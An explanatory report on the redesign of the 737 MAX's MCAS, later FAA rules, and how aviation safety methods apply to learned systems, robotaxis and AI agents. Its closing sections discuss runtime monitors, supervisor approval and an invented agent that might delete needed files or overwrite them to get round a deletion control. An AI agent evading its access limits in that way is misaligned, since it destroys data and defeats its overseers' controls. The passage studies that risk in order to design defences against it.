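The original MCAS became dangerous when one sensor gave a false reading and the pilots did not fully correct the system's response. Boeing's redesign removed that combination, and the FAA accepted it only after concluding that no failure in the system requires the crew to respond immediately. The rules have changed less. Congress gave the FAA access to more information about new designs and more control over their approval, but manufacturers still classify many failures by judging how pilots will respond, and they do not have to assign a probability to that judgment.

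### The redesigned MCAS

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. Its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, and it delegated none of the approvals for the MCAS changes to Boeing. It listed seven problems that Boeing had to solve:

| Problem | Main change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack (AOA) vane | MCAS compares both vanes and shuts off if they disagree |
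| Each trim input by the pilot allowed another command | MCAS acts only once each time the AOA becomes high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | A limit on total movement leaves the pilots enough elevator control |
| Crews could not manage the trim and the alerts together | New checklists and training, in addition to the software changes |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on most aircraft | The alert works on every MAX |
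| A rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands |
| A repair shop miscalibrated a vane and nobody noticed | The shop makes an independent final check after each repair |

Under the new logic, the computers switch off MCAS and the speed trim function for the rest of the flight if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. A light marked SPEED TRIM FAIL then comes on. The vanes differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by about 60 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, so the new logic would have kept MCAS off on all three flights. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

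When the vanes agree closely enough, the computer takes the middle of three values: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose all three are 2 degrees and one vane briefly jumps to 50. The middle value stays at 2, whereas the average of the two vanes would be 26. The result always lies between the two readings, so if one vane is correct and the other is within the 5.5-degree limit, MCAS uses a value that is at most 5.5 degrees wrong.

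MCAS can still run on a single vane in one situation, when the other vane's wiring breaks or shorts and the air data computer detects the fault and marks the reading as invalid. The remaining vane would then have to fail separately on the same flight to cause an unwanted activation. At the illustrative rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each failure, this would happen about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour on one-hour flights, provided that the failures share no cause.

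### One activation and a limit

The original MCAS reset itself whenever the pilot released the thumb switches. Boeing removed this reset, so the AOA must now fall well below the threshold and rise above it again before MCAS can activate again. If the pilot trims during an activation, MCAS pauses. It may continue afterward if the AOA is still rising, but only by what remains of the original command.

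The new MCAS can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees in one high-AOA event, however often the pilot trims. This prevents the repeated commands that made partial corrections dangerous. In the earlier example, with the old MCAS, a pilot who reversed 80 percent of each movement still lost 5 units of trim after six commands.

A single full command is still a large movement, but a pilot can now trim back without MCAS starting again five seconds later.

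Boeing added a further limit in case MCAS activates several times in quick succession. The computer records the stabilizer's position at the first activation. If the stabilizer then moves too far from that position, MCAS and speed trim switch off while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this limit to be needed, because the other changes should prevent repeated activation.

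Pulling back on the column still does not stop MCAS. Boeing reproduced the column cutout in software as a backup to the mechanical switches, but exempted MCAS's nose-down commands from it. While MCAS is active, the MAX therefore relies on the new protections instead of this older safeguard.

### A computer fault that became catastrophic

The cross-check between the two computers came from a problem unrelated to the vanes. In simulator tests for the redesign, FAA staff examined two very unlikely faults in a flight control computer's processor and memory. The faults moved the stabilizer nose-down, which the staff judged unacceptable. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), Boeing then reclassified these faults as catastrophic.

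That meant Boeing could no longer accept these faults by showing that they were rare, because each was a single failure. Boeing programmed each computer to calculate what the other's trim command should be, and to block the actual command if it differs from this calculation for a total of one second. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move about a quarter of a degree in that time.

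The cross-check protects against a faulty chip but not against false data or a mistaken requirement. According to the FAA, the standby computer calculates from the same input data as the active one. If both received the same false AOA value and applied the same rule, they would produce the same wrong command. The comparison between the vanes has to detect that kind of error.

Because the new check needs both computers, the FAA no longer lets airlines dispatch a MAX with only one working. FAA engineers also rechecked the rest of the stabilizer control system and found that some trim wires ran too close together to meet a 2007 rule. A short circuit could have affected two of them at once, so Boeing had to reroute the wiring in 12 areas of the aircraft.

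### The integrated safety assessment

Boeing had never assessed the original MCAS as one complete function. For the redesign, it prepared an integrated system safety assessment (SSA) of the speed trim system, with an emphasis on MCAS. The assessment covered the systems that supply MCAS with data and those it affects. Boeing also completed separate assessments of the flight controls and the stabilizer, with the usual functional hazard assessments, FMEA and fault trees. The integrated document let FAA engineers follow a failure across systems without searching through several reports.

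The Technical Advisory Board reviewed this work independently of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe transportation research center, and its FAA specialists had not worked on the original certification. The board asked Boeing to account for the spoilers and found inconsistent probabilities in the draft fault trees. It also asked how an error had entered the fault tree for a runaway stabilizer at low altitude, because similar errors might appear elsewhere. Boeing explained the error, and the board accepted the final integrated assessment, dated 25 August 2020.

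Board members also examined whether a faulty AOA vane could affect more than the trim system. They had noticed small roll and rudder oscillations in the data from flight 302 and asked whether the false AOA reading could make the aircraft unstable from side to side. Boeing presented an analysis with one vane reading too high, and the board accepted that the aircraft remained stable. The original assessment had lacked this kind of question, which involved tracing the effects of one false reading into a system that nobody had connected with MCAS.

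The software review shows why the wider assessment mattered. In May 2019, the board examined the evidence for the new code and had "no software development process related findings", but it had assumed that the system requirements were complete. A more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to change those requirements and add more cross-checks. The final software met the objectives for level A, the strictest level, but the most important improvements came from questioning the requirements.

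### What the pilots still have to do

Boeing broadened the opening condition of the runaway stabilizer checklist to cover movement that is continuous "or in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions", so it no longer excludes a stabilizer that moves in bursts. The checklist also includes a memorized step to relieve the force on the column with electric trim, and a note that slowing down makes the manual trim wheel easier to turn.

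The FAA and Boeing tested the new design with four airline crews in an engineering simulator. Each crew faced at least four of seven scenarios without being told which actions to take. In one, an angle-of-attack vane broke off during takeoff. In others, a vane read 40 degrees too high or had an error too small to trigger the comparison. These tests resembled the accidents much more closely than Boeing's original evaluation did.

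Four crews are too few to measure how often crews would fail. Even if all four handled a scenario perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 53 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The tests are more useful for exposing confusing features than for proving that pilots are reliable. The small sample matters less than it would have for the original MCAS, because the new design does not need pilots to respond quickly.

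The force needed to turn the trim wheel was harder to settle. According to Boeing's figures, it could exceed 50 pounds in normal and operational flight conditions. US rules set no numerical limit on this force and require only that flying the aircraft not take exceptional strength. Boeing measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up and compared this with calculations checked in flight. The FAA board accepted the result, although it could not test the forces itself in Boeing's engineering simulator.

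### A third value for the angle of attack

Comparing two vanes shows that one is wrong but not which one. The pilots of a MAX with a bad vane could still face a false stall warning and conflicting speed displays, even with MCAS switched off. In 2020, the FAA board asked Boeing to rank the IAS DISAGREE and AOA DISAGREE alerts so that crews would know what to deal with first. The board left this item open because it required a longer-term commitment from Boeing.

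The board also considered whether pilots should pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stick shaker. It recommended doing so only if pilot evaluations showed that the noise and vibration interfered with safe flying, because pulling a breaker could have unintended effects.

Congress later required better solutions to both problems. The 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern crew alerting system. Boeing had not yet obtained approval for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest models, which use an older system. In December 2022, Congress lifted this restriction but required two safety improvements for the MAX family.

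The first is an enhanced AOA system, which adds a calculated AOA value to the readings from the two vanes. If one vane disagrees with both the other vane and the calculation, the aircraft's computers can identify it as the likely source of the error. A workshop mistake that affects both vanes is also unlikely to affect the calculated value, though that value is only as accurate as its inputs.

The other improvement will let pilots shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Before shutting off a stall warning, the crew must correctly decide that the aircraft is not stalling.

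The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. The second approval triggered two deadlines for the rest of the MAX family. From October 2027, newly built MAX aircraft must have both improvements before they can receive an airworthiness certificate. From October 2029, airlines may not fly any MAX without them. Older aircraft can therefore fly without the enhanced system until almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

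This is a reasonable remedy for a faulty vane because it addresses the source of the crew's confusion. It is a weaker substitute for a modern alerting system, which would also help pilots sort through alerts from unrelated faults.

### What Congress changed in 2020

The 2020 Act dealt more directly with the gaps in the original MCAS assessment. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. For significant changes to an existing airliner, it calls for a safety assessment that considers effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must update the assessment when the design changes again and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it.

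These provisions address changes like Boeing's expansion of MCAS in March 2016. They would have required Boeing to add the low-speed version to its formal assessment and show the FAA why it thought pilots could manage it. The FAA also has a policy on how manufacturers should outline new and changed systems at the start of such a project, which makes it harder to leave a function's description scattered across revisions of older documents.

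The Act also restricts delegation. For critical design features, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human performance before it lets a company's authorized staff review the safety assessment. The FAA's review might have brought the four-second response time to its specialists' attention. But a feature counts as critical only if its failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects, so the requirement depends partly on the rating it is meant to check. Boeing's "hazardous" rating for a runaway in a wind-up turn might have been enough to trigger the FAA's review.

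### The 2024 rule

The revised rule on system safety took effect on 26 September 2024. Its largest change concerns latent failures, which manufacturers must now eliminate where practical. When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophic condition and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the rule now limits both the probability that the hidden failure is present and the probability that the other occurs.

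The FAA illustrates this with the crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, on which a thrust reverser opened in flight. A hidden failure had left the reverser one failure away from opening. The FAA later required an additional lock, so that it would take three failures instead of two for a reverser to open in flight.

The rule also states that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA had accidentally dropped this requirement from the general rule in 1970, although manufacturers continued to follow it. Another change adds the hazardous class, which engineers had long used.

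These rules would have done little to stop the original MCAS. A false vane reading was an active failure with immediate effects, so the limits on hidden failures would not have applied. The ban on single failures would have applied only if Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic.

The FAA's cost estimate suggests that the rule changed little. The agency expected almost no additional expense for manufacturers because they already had to meet similar European requirements and most of the provisions already reflected industry practice. This overlap made the rule easier to adopt and gave companies one set of requirements to follow in the United States and Europe.

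Industry groups asked the FAA to revise a separate rule on stability augmentation systems, the category that includes MCAS. The agency declined because it considered a revision unnecessary and was still discussing the guidance with other regulators.

### What the circular asks about pilots

The accompanying circular, *System Design and Analysis*, contains more that bears on MCAS. If a safety assessment relies on pilots to limit the effects of a failure, the FAA now asks the manufacturer to verify three things:

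1. The aircraft really gives the signs that the pilots are supposed to notice.
2. The pilots will recognize those signs.
3. The pilots can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time.

A manufacturer should consult pilots and human factors specialists, consider what happens if the crew responds incorrectly or not at all, and use simulator or flight tests in complex cases. If the crew may not respond in time, the manufacturer should examine the consequences and decide whether to change the procedure or the system.

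Boeing would have passed the first check for the signs it relied on, since the trim wheel turned and the control column grew heavier. The second and third checks should have been harder to pass, because the pilots had to recognize a runaway while other alerts suggested different problems. But a company could still repeat Boeing's simplified simulator test and conclude that pilots would respond. Whether the FAA accepted that evidence would depend on how closely its staff examined the test.

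A manufacturer that passes these checks may still assume that the crew will respond correctly, because the FAA says calculations of crew error probability are "not currently considered feasible". The FAA's position is partly defensible, since a poor estimate can make a weak design look precise and safe, but the agency itself relied on an estimate of crew error after the Lion Air crash.

The circular guards more strongly against assessing the effects of a faulty vane separately, as Boeing did. In it, the FAA warns that failure conditions rated minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. The agency lists sensors that feed several systems as a possible common cause, and asks manufacturers to look for causes that affect both a system and its safeguard. An engineer who followed this advice would have had several reasons to assess all the effects of one faulty vane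 on the MAX.

Following the circular is voluntary, however, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the rule.

### New editions of the industry standards

In December 2023, SAE published new editions of its standards on aircraft development and safety assessment, ARP4754B and ARP4761A. In the circular, the FAA refers to both standards without naming an edition and tells readers to use the latest one.

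ARP4761A gives more attention to the whole aircraft. It adds cascading effects analysis, in which engineers start with one failure and follow its consequences through the connected systems. It also describes model-based safety analysis.

A cascading effects analysis that started with a falsely high reading from the angle-of-attack vane would very probably have listed the stick shaker, the wrong speed display and MCAS together. It would not have shown how well pilots could cope with them, so engineers would still have had to combine the analysis with realistic tests and consider what would happen if a pilot only partly reversed MCAS's trim.

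### Recommendations that remain unfinished

The NTSB made seven recommendations in its 2019 report on the MAX. They ask for four kinds of action:

| What the NTSB asked for | What the FAA's documents show |
|---|---|
| Reassess the MAX with all the alerts that accompany a failure | The FAA reviewed the integrated assessment and tested crews in realistic scenarios |
| Do the same for other US airliners, and alert foreign regulators | In 2020, the FAA was still planning how to assess other models |
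| Develop methods to validate assumptions about pilots, then build them into the rules and guidance | The 2024 circular asks for verification but provides no standard method |
| Set standards for tools that help crews identify a fault, then require them | The 2024 circular asks for clear alerts but does not require a diagnostic tool |

The 2024 rule also responds to NTSB recommendations, but the four that the FAA names all predate the MAX crashes. One, from 2014, is still relevant to MCAS. It called for FAA engineers to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions when they introduce new technology. The circular now contains guidance on this, including advice to add a safety margin when a company cannot validate an important assumption.

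Manufacturers must justify their assumptions about pilot response times, but they have no agreed way to measure those times. The circular gives no figure to replace the old four seconds. Manufacturers can test more carefully than Boeing did, but the FAA has not told them how many crews to test, how surprised those crews should be, or how many may fail.

The changed product rule, which determines when the manufacturer of a modified aircraft must meet the latest safety requirements, has a similar gap. The 2020 Act told the FAA to reexamine it with other countries. The 2024 rule changed the requirements for airliners but not the test for when they apply. That test matters because a change can be technically important without being legally "significant." In 2020, the FAA decided that even the redesigned MCAS was not a significant change, so Boeing had to meet the existing requirements for the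 MAX rather than newer ones.

The circular does not explicitly endorse STPA either. The FAA lists FMEA, fault trees, common-cause methods and Markov analysis, which represents a system as states and the transitions between them. A manufacturer can still propose STPA, since the circular allows other methods, but would have to persuade the FAA in each case.

Discussions of MCAS usually give Markov analysis too little attention. The FAA recommends it for systems whose changing states are hard to represent in a fault tree. Engineers could have modeled MCAS's repeated commands using states such as "in trim", "partly corrected" and "out of elevator control". They would have needed to estimate how often pilots trim back fully, which is the kind of figure the FAA considers infeasible to calculate.

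### Which changes would have caught the original MCAS?

The answer depends on whether a change would have forced someone to examine the weakness or only given them a chance to notice it.

| Change | Would it have caught the original MCAS? |
|---|---|
| Updating the safety assessment after every design change | Probably, because Boeing would have had to assess the low-speed version formally |
| FAA validation of assumptions about pilots before delegation | Probably, if the FAA treated MCAS as a critical feature |
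| Checking combined effects and shared sensors | Very likely, if engineers followed one vane through every system |
| Verifying that crews recognize and handle the failure | Possibly, but a simplified simulator test might still have passed |
| Limits on latent failures | No, because the vane failure was not hidden in the relevant sense |
| An explicit ban on catastrophic single failures | No, as long as Boeing kept the "major" rating |

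The MAX's return to service is some evidence that close examination matters more than the wording of the rule. The FAA approved the redesigned MCAS a month before Congress passed the 2020 Act and almost four years before the new rule took effect. Its engineers applied the same basic requirements as for the original MCAS, yet they refused to accept the risk of a computer fault that was far less likely than a faulty angle-of-attack vane. They had seen the fault's effect on the aircraft in a simulator, and they would not rely on pilots to respond quickly.

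## Do the lessons apply to automation that learns from data?

An engineer could read the original MCAS logic in a few minutes and work out what it would do if the vane read too high. Nobody can read a trained model this way, because its developers choose the examples and the training method, and training then sets the thousands or millions of numbers that determine the output.

Engineers still need to ask what happens if an input is false and whether people can recover. But those questions are harder to answer with the usual methods when the system is a trained model. The first aviation standard for such systems will apply only where a mistake would do limited harm.

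### What a trained model does to each method

Suppose engineers replaced the MCAS rule with a neural network, a program that multiplies and adds its inputs using numbers called weights. The network takes 20 readings from around the aircraft and outputs a trim command. Its developers trained it on recorded and simulated flights, in which test pilots had marked the right command.

The functional hazard assessment (FHA) would change least. The network could trim when it should not or fail to trim when it should, and the effect on the aircraft would be the same as if a written rule had done so. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the FAA expects the usual safety assessment to determine how critical a learned function is. The severity class would still depend on the pilots' response, so a company could repeat Boeing's mistake. Recovery might even be harder.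 Pilots can learn that MCAS pauses for five seconds and starts again, but a network's unwanted commands may follow no pattern that a manual could describe.

FMEA starts with the ways a part can fail, but a network's weights don't break the way parts do. Engineers can treat the network as a block that gives too much trim, too little or none, and trace the effects. Finding the causes is much harder, and the FAA warns that the anomalous behavior of a learned system may not be identifiable. The effect of a faulty vane could depend on the other 19 readings. If each of the 20 readings can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. The FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the component, then further tests in the system and the aircraft.

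A fault tree needs a probability for the network's mistakes. Developers can measure an error rate on test examples, but that rate applies only to similar conditions, and errors often occur together. Suppose a camera system misreads 1 image in 100 and acts only after ten images in a row agree. If the errors were independent, the chance of misreading ten in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. If fog causes most of the errors, the nine images after a misread one are likely to be misread too, and the chance could approach 1 in 100.

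Development assurance loses the most effectiveness when a system learns from data. Engineers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and check each level against the one above. According to the FAA, a learned system breaks those links because nobody can trace thousands of weights to what the aircraft needs. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run also becomes less useful. A neural network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so a few tests may run every statement but reveal little about how the network handles other inputs.

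The training data take over part of the role of written requirements. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a model's behavior cannot be separated from its data and learning process. If the training flights for the invented network included no faulty vane, the developers have not specified what it should do in that case, and they may not realize it.

The FAA and NASA are exploring a framework that might fit such systems better. It has three parts:

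1. **Intent:** the developers have correctly described what the system should do.
2. **Correctness:** the system does what they described.
3. **Innocuity:** anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm.

The original MCAS code met its requirements, but it failed on intent because those requirements did not capture what the system needed to do. For systems that learn from data, the FAA considers the largest challenge to be innocuity, which means that any behavior beyond the requirements is acceptably safe, because training can produce behavior that nobody specified.

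### What aviation regulators propose

The FAA separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. A company can test a fixed model, obtain approval for that version and repeat the process for each update. A model that keeps learning may differ from the approved version after its first flight, so the approval would have to cover the learning process. The FAA considers this a research problem and a lower priority. In 2024, it thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical fixed models in three to five years.

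The agency expects its existing rules for aircraft systems, but not its software guidance, to be adequate for fixed models. It wants companies to gain experience first with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), which reports on research done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

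The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing the first detailed standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft presented to the FAA in August 2025 covers only models that are trained on labeled examples and then left unchanged. It still requires an FHA, and companies may not use it for anything above level C, the development assurance level for "major" failure conditions.

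That limit is sensible, but it would not have stopped a learned version of MCAS. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as major, so a company that made the same judgment could use the new standard. The draft also leaves out human factors, which Boeing misjudged. The FAA would address them under its existing rules for all automation, but Boeing's assessment passed under similar rules.

EASA is writing rules as well as guidance. Its first proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends it as a framework that could later extend to all of aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of further guidance on operations where the human user is remote or absent.

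| Document | Status in late 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, with no date for the advisory circulars that would follow | Fixed models and low-risk uses first |
| EASA rule proposal | Published in November 2025 and still a proposal in September 2026 | General framework that needs further rules for each area |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Guidance rather than rules |
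| SAE International and EUROCAE standard | Draft; about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot | Fixed models, level C at most |

The joint standard is late. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the responsible group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed a target of 31 December when last checked in October. The group plans to publish an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, in June 2027.

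Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reports that the first European approvals may be for systems that warn pilots about overrunning the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Starting with warnings is cautious because the pilots still fly the aircraft, but warnings can also do harm, as the false stall warnings on the MAX showed.

### A monitor with a simpler fallback

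Engineers could give a learned component a more critical job if something simpler limited the damage it could do. This approach, called runtime assurance, works in three steps:

1. The learned component produces a command.
2. A separate monitor, with rules that engineers can read and test, compares the command with fixed limits.
3. If the command exceeds a limit, the monitor blocks it and a simpler backup takes over.

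The redesigned MCAS has a similar safeguard: it switches off if the stabilizer moves too far from its position at the first activation. If a learned component gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these commands, dangerous commands get through at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures, the monitor could miss only one in a million.

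The FAA wants researchers to answer three questions about such designs. Have engineers correctly defined what the monitor should allow? How confident can they be in the backup? And if the backup can guarantee safety, why not use it all the time?

The usual answer to the last question is a backup that is safe but does less. For MCAS, the backup could have been to do nothing, since Boeing rated the loss of the function as minor. A driverless car on a freeway has no equally easy option, because stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash.

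Monitors can also check the inputs. The safety assessment in *CoDANN II*, EASA and Daedalean's report on neural networks in aviation, includes detecting inputs unlike the training data. This could catch a kind of camera image that was absent from the training data, but it might not catch a constant error like that of the vane on the Lion Air aircraft.

### Driverless cars: a good average and a recurring hazard

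Carmakers already have a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers cases in which the specification is incomplete or the technology is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers sort driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
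|---|---|---|
| Known | Keep them safe | Change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for them through analysis, simulation and road tests |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. It would cover a false vane reading, while ISO 21448 would cover a trim rule that lets partial corrections accumulate. The MAX accidents required both problems, so two teams that each applied one standard could still have missed the combination.

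A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies it to a learned object detector and builds an assurance argument, often called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026), and another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

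The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second such halt of the year.

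Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the ban alongside the company's overall record of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo says this amounts to 841 fewer crashes, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected from human drivers.

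An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco.

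The crash figures and the ban are compatible, because an average can hide a rare situation that the system handles badly. Suppose that 1 mile in 1,000 passes a construction zone and that the cars are 20 times as dangerous there as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would rise by only 1.9 percent:

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 1.019

Even a long driving record is weak evidence about very rare events. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. If a given kind of accident had never happened in that time, Waymo could claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such accidents was below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 200 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. Human drivers do not meet the aviation limit either, so this comparison does not show that the cars are worse than human drivers.

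Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back. A learned perception system, an outdated map or a faulty planning rule could each send a car into a closed lane. If the cause is in a trained model, engineers cannot confirm a fix by reading a changed line of code. They have to test the fix in many construction zones, including some laid out differently from those in the earlier incidents.

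California acted on warning signs before anyone was injured, whereas the FAA let the MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people. A ban also carries risk, because some passengers will travel in cars driven by people instead. By Waymo's figures, each million miles that shifts to human drivers would add about three injury crashes. But those figures are averages, so they do not show whether its cars are safer than human drivers near freeway construction, which was the question before the regulator.

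### General-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that gives commands to other software to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. MCAS had one function and could move one part of the aircraft, whereas an agent may receive a new task every few minutes. Engineers who begin an FHA by listing an agent's functions will therefore struggle to complete the list. EASA suggests that regulators ask what an AI system should not be used for, which at least sets a boundary on its use.

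STPA may suit agents better because it begins with commands rather than failed parts. Thomas and Van Houdt include AI among the causes of accidents that STPA's underlying theory covers. The specialists in their evaluation also saw STPA as a way to assess new technologies with no history of failure rates. Their projects tested it on aviation systems, so the case for using it on agents depends more on reasoning than on test results.

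The table applies the four kinds of unsafe command to an invented agent that tidies a company's files. The command is "delete".

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent keeps personal data that the company must erase |
| Given when unsafe | It deletes the only copy of a file that someone needs |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It deletes the originals before the backup has finished |
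| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It clears the chosen folder and continues into the next one |

These examples lead to the constraint that the agent must be unable to delete a file until separate software has confirmed that a backup exists. This protects the file whether the agent has misread an instruction, received false data or processed a malicious message, and it doesn't require anyone to explain the model's output.

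However, an agent may be able to reach the same result in another way. If it can write and run programs, it could overwrite the file instead of deleting it. Engineers could list every command MCAS gave to the trim motor, but they may not be able to list everything a general-purpose agent could do. Restricting the agent's access shortens the list but makes the agent less useful.

A safety case for the agent would have the same problem. The company could argue that the agent cannot destroy data because it can write only to copies, and support this with tests of the access controls. To argue that the agent will always choose the right file, the company would need evidence of how the model behaves on tasks that nobody has yet given it.

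Aviation companies already have to consider general-purpose models as office tools. The FAA thinks a language model might eventually review all the documents for an aircraft and find gaps between them, a task too large for any one person. Such a review could have helped with Boeing's scattered documents on MCAS. But the FAA also warns that the models' output can include fabricated material. EASA proposes to judge these tools by how much people rely on them. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output.

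### Can a supervisor step in?

Companies often rely on a person to watch an automated system and correct its mistakes, as Boeing relied on pilots. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. It wants authorities to ask whether a person can realistically do this job in both normal and abnormal conditions. Neither EASA's paper nor the FAA's roadmap includes measurements of how often supervisors catch errors.

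The slow responses in studies of airline pilots give some reason for doubt, but those studies do not measure how quickly someone supervising software in an office would respond. That person may have no training for the task but may also have more time.

Speed matters here as it did with MCAS. If an agent gives one command per second and the supervisor takes ten seconds to notice a mistake, ten more commands will have gone through. Requiring approval before each command removes the delay but creates a lot of repetitive work. If an agent asks for approval 1,000 times a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the supervisor stops 95 percent of the harmful ones, a harmful command still gets through about once every 20 days.

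A company can make better use of the supervisor by asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, and by giving the supervisor enough time and information to judge them. The FAA also argues that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer, which is why it rejects describing AI as a copilot. On that view, a designer cannot excuse a dangerous command by saying that someone was supposed to be watching.

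### How far the comparison with aviation holds

The FAA wants engineers to fit AI into aviation's existing way of working. It credits the industry's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and managing risks in service. Other industries could adopt all of these without being able to interpret a model's weights. They could also adopt the habit of deciding how bad an outcome would be before debating how likely it is.

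The argument against borrowing aviation's methods is that they depend on conditions that AI agents mostly lack. Airliners keep the same basic design for decades, manufacturers collect failure data from millions of flights, and pilots train for the particular aircraft. A company may replace the model behind an agent within months, and its customers, most of whom have no special training, may use the agent for tasks the developers never considered. People may also try to trick an agent into doing harm, and unlike a broken vane, they can adapt to the defenses against them. The draft joint standard leaves out information security as well as human factors.

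Under these conditions, a fault tree full of guessed probabilities could create false confidence, because it would look as precise as one based on measurements. The same danger exists for systems without AI. Boeing had a stable aircraft family, decades of data and trained pilots, and its assessment was still wrong about how people would respond.

The objection therefore applies more to aviation's numerical risk estimates than to its design principles. An estimate that an agent makes one harmful mistake in a million commands may be useless after the next update. A limit on which files the agent can change will still hold, as long as it is enforced outside the model and the company rechecks it whenever the agent gains new access.
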